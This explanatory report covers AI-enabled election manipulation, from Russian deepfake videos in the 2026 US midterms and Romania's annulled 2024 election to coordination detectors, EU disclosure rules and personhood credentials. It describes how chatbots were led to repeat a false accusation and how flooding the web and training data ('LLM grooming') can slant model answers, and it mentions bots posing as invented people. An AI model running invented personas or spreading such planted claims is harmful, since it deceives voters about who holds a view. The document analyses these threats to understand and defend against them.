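In early September 2026, AI-fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats began to appear on X. Some urged people to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and scores of other clips made false allegations about Democratic candidates. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts. Gordon's *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm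 elections* (2026) says that Bloomberg attributed the accounts to a Russian operation called Matryoshka, and cites a Politico report that Russian operations had particularly targeted candidates who support Ukraine.

A false view count is a simple form of manufactured consensus. It suggests that many people found a video worth watching, which may encourage others to watch it, though it doesn't show that anyone agrees with the video. It also makes the operation harder to assess, because journalists and researchers often use views to estimate reach. Operators have reason to inflate the count to impress their superiors in Moscow as well as US voters.

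### The video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Nobody has said whether bots inflated this count, but the manipulation of other videos that autumn is a reason to treat it with caution.

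Independent researchers linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the group's latest material had also shared its earlier videos, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that AI had probably generated the Talarico video. He called a similar video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake". The Brown video used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a real former intern of Brown's, who said the claims attributed to her were completely made up. A week after the Talarico video appeared, copies of the videos were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

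The morning after the Talarico video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. All three repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the subject.

Someone who doubts a video from an unknown account may ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot repeats the accusation, it seems to confirm it independently, even though both come from the same source. However, NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many voters asked the question or believed the answer. Its question also mentioned the accusation, so the test doesn't show whether the chatbots would have raised it unprompted.

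### When copies look like agreement

A chatbot that searches the web reads some of the pages it finds and summarises what they have in common. If eight sites make the same claim, it may count them as eight independent sources even though seven copied the first, just as a reader may mistake one person's ten accounts for ten people. Rewording the copies makes the problem worse, because software can easily discard exact duplicates but has more difficulty recognising that differently worded pages share an origin.

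New claims are especially vulnerable because few reliable pages discuss them, a gap researchers call a data void. Suppose an operator publishes 100 copies of a false story, and a search tool picks ten pages at random from those that match a user's question. If 1,000 genuine pages discuss the subject, about one of the ten will be a copy, but if only five genuine pages do, nine or ten will be copies. Real search engines favour established sites, but this protects users only after those sites have covered the subject.

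Copies can also enter a model's training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe attempts by state-aligned groups to flood the web with material intended to influence search and chatbot answers, often called LLM grooming. They cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material made downloadable models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. That experiment shows that the method can work, but not how much the material influences commercial chatbots.

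The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that they were intended for software. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less disinformation when they tested four chatbots for a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers attributed these cases mainly to data voids rather than successful grooming. The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard includes prompts that assume a false claim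 is true and others that a propagandist might write, so its figure is more a stress-test result than an estimate of what ordinary users see.

The Talarico case fits the data-void explanation well. The chatbots repeated the claim within a day, before there was much authoritative reporting to contradict it and probably too soon for new training data to be the cause. The Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them. Either way, a chatbot could reduce the danger by telling users when only a few weak sources support a claim.

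### American campaigns use AI too

Much of the AI-generated material that voters saw in 2026 was domestic. The Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks political advertising, identified 220 ads made with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes these numbers and the project's warning that they are "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect, which also makes the size of the increase uncertain. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in making American elections look bad, but the figures come from the Wesleyan project.

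One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". An ad like this can deceive voters about a candidate as badly as a Russian video can. But if it names its sponsor, voters know who is responsible, and it doesn't mislead them about how many people hold a view. The sponsor is also easier to hold accountable under American law than an operator in Moscow.

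Domestic campaigns have also begun trying to influence chatbots' answers. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to influence them, while a conservative organisation studies which sources the models cite. These groups work openly, but they seek the same influence over AI answers that foreign propagandists may want.

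### Weaker federal defences

The US government dismantled many of its defences against foreign influence before the midterms. Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes cuts at four agencies:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lost more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, between January and August 2025. It then scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved many of the centre's duties to other offices.
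- The FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared information with state officials and social media companies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections.
- The State Department closed the Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda.

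The government also stopped warning the public. In 2024, intelligence agencies sometimes issued statements about foreign threats more than once a week. According to Matishak, officials told Congress in September 2026 that they would write two more classified reports before the election but release no further public warnings. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, then told Politico about Russia's campaign against congressional candidates. Opponents of the party under attack can dismiss a warning from its members more easily than one from an intelligence agency.

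Election officials might not cooperate with the federal government even if the money is restored. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that many of them no longer trust it and would refuse its help. States run American elections, and some state officials said they had filled the gaps themselves. University researchers and private companies traced the Talarico video quickly without federal help. But researchers and companies cannot intercept messages or run informants, so they may miss operations that leave fewer public traces.

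Claims of foreign interference can themselves threaten an election. In a televised address in the summer of 2026, President Trump said that American elections had been vulnerable to rigging and accused China of illicitly acquiring 220 million voter files. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that he gave no evidence that elections had been disrupted and that the voter data was publicly accessible. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* reports that legislators prepared in case he refused to accept the midterm results. If a government used alleged interference to overturn an election, citizens would lose their power to reverse its decisions, whether or not the foreign operation had changed any votes.

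### Mali and Ethiopia

Foreign operators are only part of the problem in many countries. In Mali, the army, armed groups, foreign governments and contractors each promote their own account of the ongoing war. About 68% of the journalists and media workers in one survey said they worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security and justice. Claims can therefore spread widely before anyone checks them. Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali because they consider it a likely place for AI swarms to do serious harm, but they cite no swarm operating there.

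In Ethiopia, the state organises much of the manipulation. It has built what researchers call a "media army", which includes paid activists and influencers, and it enlists supporters abroad to repeat its messages. Former officials and pro-government accounts have helped spread AI-generated images, videos and songs on X and TikTok that promote Ethiopia's campaign for access to the Red Sea. The government has also used the language of fact-checking in its own communications. Giving such a government more power to police disinformation could help it manipulate opinion further.

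A government may also block its citizens' access to a platform that acts against it. When Facebook suspended accounts linked to Uganda's government during the 2021 election, the authorities blocked Facebook. Schroeder and colleagues report no measured effects of AI campaigns on opinions or votes in Mali or Ethiopia, so these cases show only how manipulation could work there.

### What is known about effects on votes

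A classified review completed in 2025 found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to Matishak's sources. It also found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, with Russia's the most significant. The public account leaves out how the agencies defined success and whether they tried to estimate changes in votes. Linzer and Harper (2025) similarly conclude in *Countdown to the Midterms* that generative AI did not cause the widespread catastrophic effects some feared in 2024, but they warn that this should not be taken as a sign of stability.

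*The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that voters overcame attempts at election subversion in 2026. It assesses the election as a whole, not the effect of foreign videos. The published accounts of the celebrity clips and the Talarico video describe who probably made them and how they spread, but don't estimate how many votes they changed.

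If all 850,000 views of the Talarico video came from different Texas voters and 1% of them switched to his opponent, 8,500 votes would change. That is about 0.1% of the roughly 8 million votes cast in the state's 2022 midterm election, and it would change the margin by about 0.2 points. The 1% is only a guess. Many of the real viewers must have lived elsewhere or watched more than once, and some may have been bots, but this rough estimate also leaves out people who saw copies of the video or heard the claim from a chatbot.

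A better estimate would need a study like the one of Twitter in 2016, with repeated surveys of the same voters and records of what they saw, including the answers chatbots gave them. The researchers would also have to ask when each person voted, because Texans who cast early ballots while the chatbots were repeating the accusation could not change their votes once they learned it was false.

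## Romania's annulled election of 2024

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of a hidden online campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had won the first round. Nobody had measured how many votes the campaign gained him.

### From first place to exclusion

Georgescu, a far-right independent, told the electoral authority that he had spent nothing on his campaign. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), polls gave him less than 1% at the start of November, 6.2% in the middle of the month and 10.6% just before the vote. On 24 November he won 22.94%, or 2,120,401 votes. Elena Lasconi came second with 1,772,500, which was 2,740 more than the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu and Lasconi were to meet in a run-off on 8 December.

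The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) records that the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election, unanimously and on its own initiative. International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024) notes that Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off. Polls for the run-off had ranged from a narrow lead for Lasconi to 63–37 for Georgescu.

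In March 2025 the Central Electoral Bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban. George Simion, a nationalist allied with him, won the first round in May with about 41%. On 18 May Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion by 53.6% to 46.4%.

### What the intelligence notes established

The strongest evidence in the notes concerns coordination. Organisers used a Telegram channel to tell supporters which videos, hashtags and emoji to post on TikTok, and how to alter copied clips so that the platform would treat them as original. The intelligence service also described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Some of these accounts dated from 2016, before TikTok existed under that name, and Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) treated this as a reason to doubt the service's whole version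 of events. The service replied that TikTok had inherited accounts from an older app, Musical.ly, and that people often trade ready-made accounts (Stiripesurse.ro's *SRI specifications regarding TikTok network*).

There is much less evidence of automation. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) calls the 25,000 accounts "bot accounts", but the intelligence service found that they did not share internet addresses as bots typically do. The service's second note, *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), reports TikTok's view that the campaign used no bot farms on the platform and that the accounts basically belonged to "coordinated volunteers". Of 1,183 accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on all their videos, TikTok judged that 76 existed only to promote Georgescu.

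TikTok blocked 4.4 million fake likes and 1.6 million fake follow requests between 5 and 14 December, after the first round on 24 November, according to InfoRadar (2025), a site run by the defence ministry. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* reports no artificial amplification up to election day. Views of the campaign's material surged into the hundreds of millions only after 25 November, too late to affect the first-round vote.

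The Constitutional Court cited the "non-transparent use" of artificial intelligence, but neither the intelligence service's two notes nor the ministry's mention AI. The judges may have meant TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is a form of AI. Nothing in these notes suggests that language models wrote posts or ran accounts.

The closest thing to manufactured consensus was a campaign that paid more than 100 influencers, with about 8 million active followers between them, to describe an ideal president without naming anyone. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. Many comments under each video named Georgescu, and the ministry found signs that some came from fake accounts. Viewers would have seen a familiar influencer describe a good leader, then many strangers who seemed to have thought of Georgescu independently.

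Some of the money was Romanian. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian citizen, paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users promoting Georgescu. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, then part of the government, had paid for the influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. These findings do not show that Georgescu arranged any of the payments.

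The least certain claim is that a foreign state directed the campaign. The ministry based it on the campaign's similarity to Russia's use of unwitting influencers in Ukraine before the invasion. Snoop's report weakens that argument considerably. The second intelligence note states that a state actor "allegedly" coordinated the accounts, but does not name the state. It also counts more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and concludes that the attacker's resources resembled a state's, although, according to the note, the service had no clear data on who the attacker was or what effect the attacks had. A second agency, which centralised the results, acknowledged attacks but reported no break-in, according to SpotMedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*.

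Later allegations were more direct. According to Ernst's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections*, the French outlet Mediapart cited unnamed French officials in reporting that Romania had traced the cyberattacks to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia had the motive and a record of such operations elsewhere, but the published notes do not prove that it ran the TikTok campaign.

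### Could the campaign have changed the result?

Georgescu would have finished behind Ciolacu and missed the run-off if about 350,000 of his voters, or one in six, had stayed at home. That is a large effect for an online campaign, though not absurd for a candidate few voters had heard of a month earlier.

The race for second place was far closer. If the campaign took 2,741 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who would face Georgescu in the run-off. That difference is about 0.13% of Georgescu's total, too small an effect for any survey to detect. But a newspaper error or a rainy morning in one region could also shift that many votes, so a rule that annulled elections whenever an irregularity might have done so would overturn most close results.

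Georgescu's rise in the polls coincided with the burst of activity on TikTok. This timing fits the intelligence service's claim that the campaign secured his victory, but it doesn't show how much of the rise the campaign caused. Even the final polls missed about half of his support, so many voters must have decided very late, kept their preference from pollsters or belonged to groups the polls didn't reach. Many voters also still wanted a candidate like him after the campaign ended. Simion's first-round share in 2025 was larger than the 36.8% that he and Georgescu had won together in 2024, although anger about the annulment may have added to it.

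### The arguments over the ruling

The Court reasoned that voters have a right to accurate information about candidates and to protection from unlawful influence. Romanian law requires campaign material to be labelled, and Georgescu's was not. According to the intelligence service, TikTok heavily filtered the posts of rival candidates but treated Georgescu's as entertainment and showed them without restriction. If so, he gained reach by breaking a rule that his rivals obeyed. Voters can't discount paid content if they don't know it is paid for, and on this view their choice was not free even if they would have voted the same way.

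There is also a practical argument for annulment. If judges could annul an election only with proof that a hidden campaign had changed the outcome, they could almost never do so, and the best-hidden campaigns would be the least likely to be punished.

Opponents reply that the judges cancelled 9.2 million votes, 7.1 million of them for other candidates, without estimating how many the campaign had affected. The Constitutional Court inferred hidden spending partly from the "common knowledge" that campaigns cost money, according to summaries of the ruling by the European Court of Human Rights and Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. That is a fair reason to disbelieve a declared budget of zero, but it reveals little about who paid or what the money achieved. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the decision "extreme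 and deeply concerning", particularly since the same judges had upheld the result four days earlier. Lasconi, who had qualified for the run-off, called the ruling illegal, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*.

That last analysis, by a Polish research institute, also shows how a suspicion can come to be presented as fact. It describes Georgescu's campaign as "possibly supported by Russia" but a few sentences later treats the affair as proof that Russia is able and willing to interfere.

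### The Venice Commission's standard

The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, on constitutional law. It declined to judge the Romanian facts, but the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) explains when a court may annul an election:

- Annulment must be a last resort, because voters need to trust that their vote is final.
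- Clearly established facts must prove violations of the law so serious that they may have influenced the outcome. The Commission considers proof of an actual effect "too high a hurdle".
- A court that acts on its own initiative has to explain what evidence it relied on and why that evidence convinced it. It must also let the affected candidates respond.
- Classified intelligence can provide context but cannot be the only basis for the decision.
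- Annulling the result must do less harm than accepting it.

The Commission also separates what a campaign says from how it is paid for and disclosed. It doubts that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, since freedom of expression protects most political claims, including many that opponents call disinformation. Judges can, however, check hidden funding and missing labels against a rule, though they must still decide whether a stranger's online support counts as part of the candidate's campaign.

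Earlier annulments mostly concerned the vote itself. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 over the handling of postal ballots and the early release of results, without evidence of deliberate fraud. In such cases a court can often count the ballots involved and compare them with the winning margin, but it cannot count the ballots affected by a video that voters watched.

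The Romanian ruling is strongest on whether violations occurred, since TikTok confirmed Peșchir's payments and anyone could see that the labels were missing. Its reasoning and procedure are weaker. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations. Iohannis had declassified the notes, but they are summaries that outsiders cannot check against the underlying data. The Commission also lists Romania among the countries whose law appears to require that irregularities more likely than not affected the result, but the Court relied instead on its general constitutional power to oversee presidential elections. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards.

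### Later investigations

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint in early 2025 without deciding whether the annulment was justified. The right to free elections in the European Convention covers elections to a legislature, and the judges found that Romania's president is not part of one.

Romanian prosecutors have since brought several cases against Georgescu. In August 2026 the High Court cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others on charges of acting against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors allege that the defendants planned violent unrest after the annulment. Georgescu is also on trial for fascist propaganda, and in November prosecutors charged him with a €1.1 million fraud unrelated to the campaign, according to Veridica's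 *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*. No conviction in these cases would show that the TikTok campaign changed the vote.

The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days after the intelligence notes became public. The European Commission, which has legal powers to demand TikTok's data, opened an investigation in December 2024 into whether the platform had met its legal duties during the election. It could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but nearly two years later, in October 2026, it was still asking TikTok for evidence (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)).

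### Two ways to be wrong

A state that cannot measure manipulation may accept a corrupted result or cancel a sound one. Let p be the probability that illegal campaigning changed the outcome, A the harm of accepting a corrupted result and C the harm of cancelling a sound one. Cancelling does less expected harm when

p > C / (A + C)

If cancelling a sound election is as bad as accepting a corrupted result, judges should cancel when the probability of corruption is above one half. If accepting a corrupted result is three times as bad, they should cancel when the probability is above one quarter. In Romania nobody could estimate this probability with any confidence, and people who disagreed about Georgescu also disagreed about how bad each mistake would be.

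The size of C depends heavily on what happens after the annulment. If citizens can choose again among the same candidates within months, now knowing about the hidden campaign, they lose time and some trust but still make the decision. Barring Georgescu took part of that decision away. His supporters could still vote for Simion, who received more than 5 million votes, but they could not confirm or reverse their original choice. Letting Georgescu run would have given a second chance to someone who had benefited from illegal campaigning. Still, the Venice Commission found in 2009 that most of its member states allowed such candidates to run again, and no court had convicted Georgescu of anything when the Bureau excluded him.

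The official response also did damage. Tens of thousands of people protested, and Iohannis stayed in office past the end of his term until he resigned in February 2025. In an October 2025 report, Simion's party, AUR (2025), claimed that the authorities had annulled the election because those in power did not want the winner, and had then imposed their own president. The claim leaves out the violations that TikTok confirmed, but it is harder to rebut because the court published so little evidence.

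A foreign attacker that interferes in an election may get a friendly candidate into office, but it can also gain if judges annul the result, by telling citizens that their votes don't count and reusing the story elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia may be planning violent protests after the Moldovan elections* describes an apparent Kremlin effort to spread claims about election annulment in neighbouring Moldova. An attacker might not need to persuade any voters if it could leave enough traces of interference to make a court doubt the result. Someone could also fake illegal support for a candidate they wanted disqualified, so courts have a strong reason to establish who ran a campaign before they punish the person it promoted.

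Acting before the vote would have been much less disruptive than annulling it. TikTok noticed a campaign promoting Georgescu in 2020 and labelled it suspicious in 2021. The Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of his unlabelled material on 20 November 2024, four days before the first round, and TikTok replied on 22 November that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The intelligence service found that people in the country could still see some of them on election day.

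## Defences: detecting coordination, labelling AI and verifying people

Romania's judges had to choose between two bad outcomes because nobody had stopped a hidden campaign before the vote. Platforms and governments have three main ways to act earlier. They can look for accounts that secretly work together, require labels on bots and AI-written material, or ask each speaker to prove they are a distinct human.

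### How software infers coordination

A coordination detector doesn't judge whether a post is true. It looks for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would, for instance by posting the same text or links at almost the same time. Busy accounts will match sometimes by chance, so the software adjusts for how much each one posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, score each pair of channels on the messaging service Telegram as

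w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of messages, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches score 0.05. Two channels with 40 posts each and 10 matches score 0.25, which is much more suspicious. The software then ranks channels by their strongest links.

Older detectors look for signs of copying, which are scarcer when AI varies the wording. Newer detectors compare the meanings of posts, even across languages, but people who sincerely agree also write posts with similar meanings.

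Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested both kinds of method by inserting fictional AI-written campaigns among the real posts of up to 195 Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, so they knew which channels were fake. Each of the older methods worked only when a campaign left the trace it was designed to detect. Matching by meaning found every campaign that repeated its message often, including those in two languages, but performed poorly on campaigns that repeated it less.

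Catching quiet campaigns also meant flagging many genuine channels. When the researchers set the meaning-based detector to find 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, it also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, it would flag eight correctly and about 32 wrongly. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A detector based on shared wording made the opposite mistake during the Iran war, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels.

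Even a much more accurate detector would make many false accusations on a large platform, because most accounts are genuine. For the louder campaigns, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. If it did equally well on a platform where one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, the share of flagged accounts that were fake could be as low as

(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.003 × 0.999) ≈ 21%

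Nearly four in five of the flagged accounts would then belong to real users. Suspending them all automatically would damage public debate more than many manipulation campaigns do.

Genuine movements are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged, because their members share slogans and links and often post together at an organiser's request. People persuaded by a campaign also start to resemble it. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, the detector wrongly flagged some of the independent channels that had picked up the campaigns' claims.

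Combining several signals may help detect coordination. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) combined variety of vocabulary, bursts of activity, repeated rhetoric and similarity of meaning. The pro-Russian channel Rybar scored high on similarity of meaning but lowest overall. This shows that the signals can disagree, but the study can't show which is right because the researchers didn't know which channels were really coordinated.

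### Human judgement and its biases

People can add information that software lacks. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 80 bots that adapted their behaviour. Combining participants' reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding bots without mistaking people for bots, native English speakers scored 0.516 and non-native speakers scored 0.153. User reports may therefore protect some communities much less than others. Only 86 people took an active part, and the researchers paid them extra for accuracy, so ordinary users may do worse.

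Outside experiments, people mostly suspect established accounts of being bots, rather than new or anonymous-looking ones. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots* (Elmas, 2026) examined 1.2 million checks that members of the public ran on Twitter accounts between 2020 and 2023. The typical suspect had been on Twitter for almost four years, about twice as long as the typical active account, and had more followers. Accounts that many people suspected did have higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended. However, Elmas also cites research showing that people increasingly call opponents bots to discredit them.

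Schroeder and colleagues suggest a milder use of detection than suspending accounts. Platforms could offer optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them. Someone wrongly labelled would then lose some readers rather than their account, although swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled. The researchers don't expect any detector to stop every campaign, but they aim to make campaigns costlier to run and more likely to be discovered.

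Detecting coordination is best suited to campaigns in which one operator runs many accounts, such as the one in which a commercial firm used Claude to run more than 100 personas. It would have helped less against the Zurich bots, which rarely appeared in the same thread. It would not help against an invented poll or a slanted chatbot, because neither relies on a group of fake accounts.

### The European Union's AI Act

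Disclosure rules target false identities rather than coordination. The EU's rules are the broadest and have been introduced in stages. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some parts of the AI Act but kept the main date for its disclosure rules, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception by AI | February 2025 |
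| Bots and chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Professional users must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers must put machine-readable marks in AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Extra duties for AI intended to influence votes | December 2027 |

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists first among nine forbidden practices, might not cover an AI swarm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts people's behaviour or aims to, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Regulators need not prove an intention to manipulate, as Future of Privacy Forum's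 *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. A swarm of invented citizens is plainly deceptive, but regulators would find it hard to show significant harm because researchers have so much trouble measuring any effect on opinion.

The disclosure duty is easier to enforce because it requires no proof of harm. It covers AI bots on social networks, as the European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Developers must also design AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, which would expose a hidden organiser as well as a false identity. The guidelines don't bind courts. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

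The rules allow a good deal of undisclosed AI text. The bot rule doesn't apply when a person posts what a model wrote. The labelling rule exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. It also exempts text that a human has properly reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. These exemptions protect ordinary writers who use AI, but they also cover a volunteer who posts AI-written political messages as a hobby. Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt too, so researchers running an experiment like the Zurich one might not have to disclose their bots under this law, though research ethics rules would still apply.

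The duties for election systems will cover chatbots that campaigns build to win votes, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, which analyses the Commission's draft guidelines. Campaigns may still use these chatbots if they meet the requirements, including a risk assessment. A general chatbot is not covered if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. It is less clear how regulators would discover a hidden instruction to slant the chatbot's answers on a related subject.

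Labelling the Zurich bots as AI would have ruined their invented identities, because readers would not accept personal testimony from a machine. A labelling requirement would have done little about the Russian videos of 2026, because a foreign intelligence service that already lies about who is speaking won't label its videos honestly.

### California's bot law and other state rules

A California law in force since July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Clear disclosure is enough to comply. Because it is limited to sales and elections, the law does not cover most of the deceptions described so far. The Zurich bots were neither selling anything nor seeking votes, and the South Coast emails concerned a board's decision.

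More than half of US states also regulate AI in election messages. Most of their laws require labels on deepfakes of candidates or ban deceptive ones close to an election. These laws could apply to a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime, but not to a thousand invented supporters who describe that candidate's policies accurately.

Some of these laws have failed in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. One required large platforms to remove or label it, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted its distribution, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

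### What a label changes

Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an AI expert had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed them. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

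The 2024 experiment involved 1,601 Americans, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label also described the AI as an expert, and a plainer label might have had more effect. Results from earlier studies conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author. However, people can still be influenced by an argument they judge unpersuasive.

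People who respond to an argument's content can reasonably give little weight to who wrote it. A label matters more when readers are judging how many people hold a view. Someone who sees ten endorsements labelled as AI knows that one operator may have produced them all, and can avoid counting them as the views of ten citizens. Gallegos and colleagues showed each person a single message, so they couldn't test this use of labels. Labels may only partly protect readers, since some participants in the charity experiment by Feng and colleagues followed a group they knew was artificial.

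Partial labelling could also backfire. Elmas cites an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in which AI labels made labelled material seem less authentic and the unlabelled material around it seem more authentic. If honest users label their posts and hostile operators don't, the hostile posts may gain credibility. A labelling rule therefore needs some enforcement. The rule can also make enforcement easier, because a platform can remove an undisclosed bot for breaking it without judging the opinions the bot posts.

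### Personhood credentials

A label identifies machines that admit to being machines. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose the reverse, which is to let people prove that they are people without revealing who they are. One way to build such a system works as follows:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold its credential, perhaps by meeting them, inspecting an identity document or scanning part of their body.
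2. The person's phone generates a secret number, k, which stays on the phone. The issuer adds a matching public code to its list of valid credentials.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the phone holds a secret matching one of the codes on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also sends a tag made for that website alone:

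tag = H(k, website)

H is a hash function, a calculation that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A person always produces the same tag on a given site, so the site can refuse them a second account. Their tags on different sites look unrelated, and the issuer can't connect the tags to the person even if it pools its records with the sites.

Credentials limit how many accounts each person can have. With one issuer, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts would have to recruit, pay or rob 10,000 people to get their credentials. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers and can't tell when they belong to the same person, the operator could get those accounts from 2,000 people. One person could also pose as five, and Asch needed fewer than five people to produce the full effect of a false majority.

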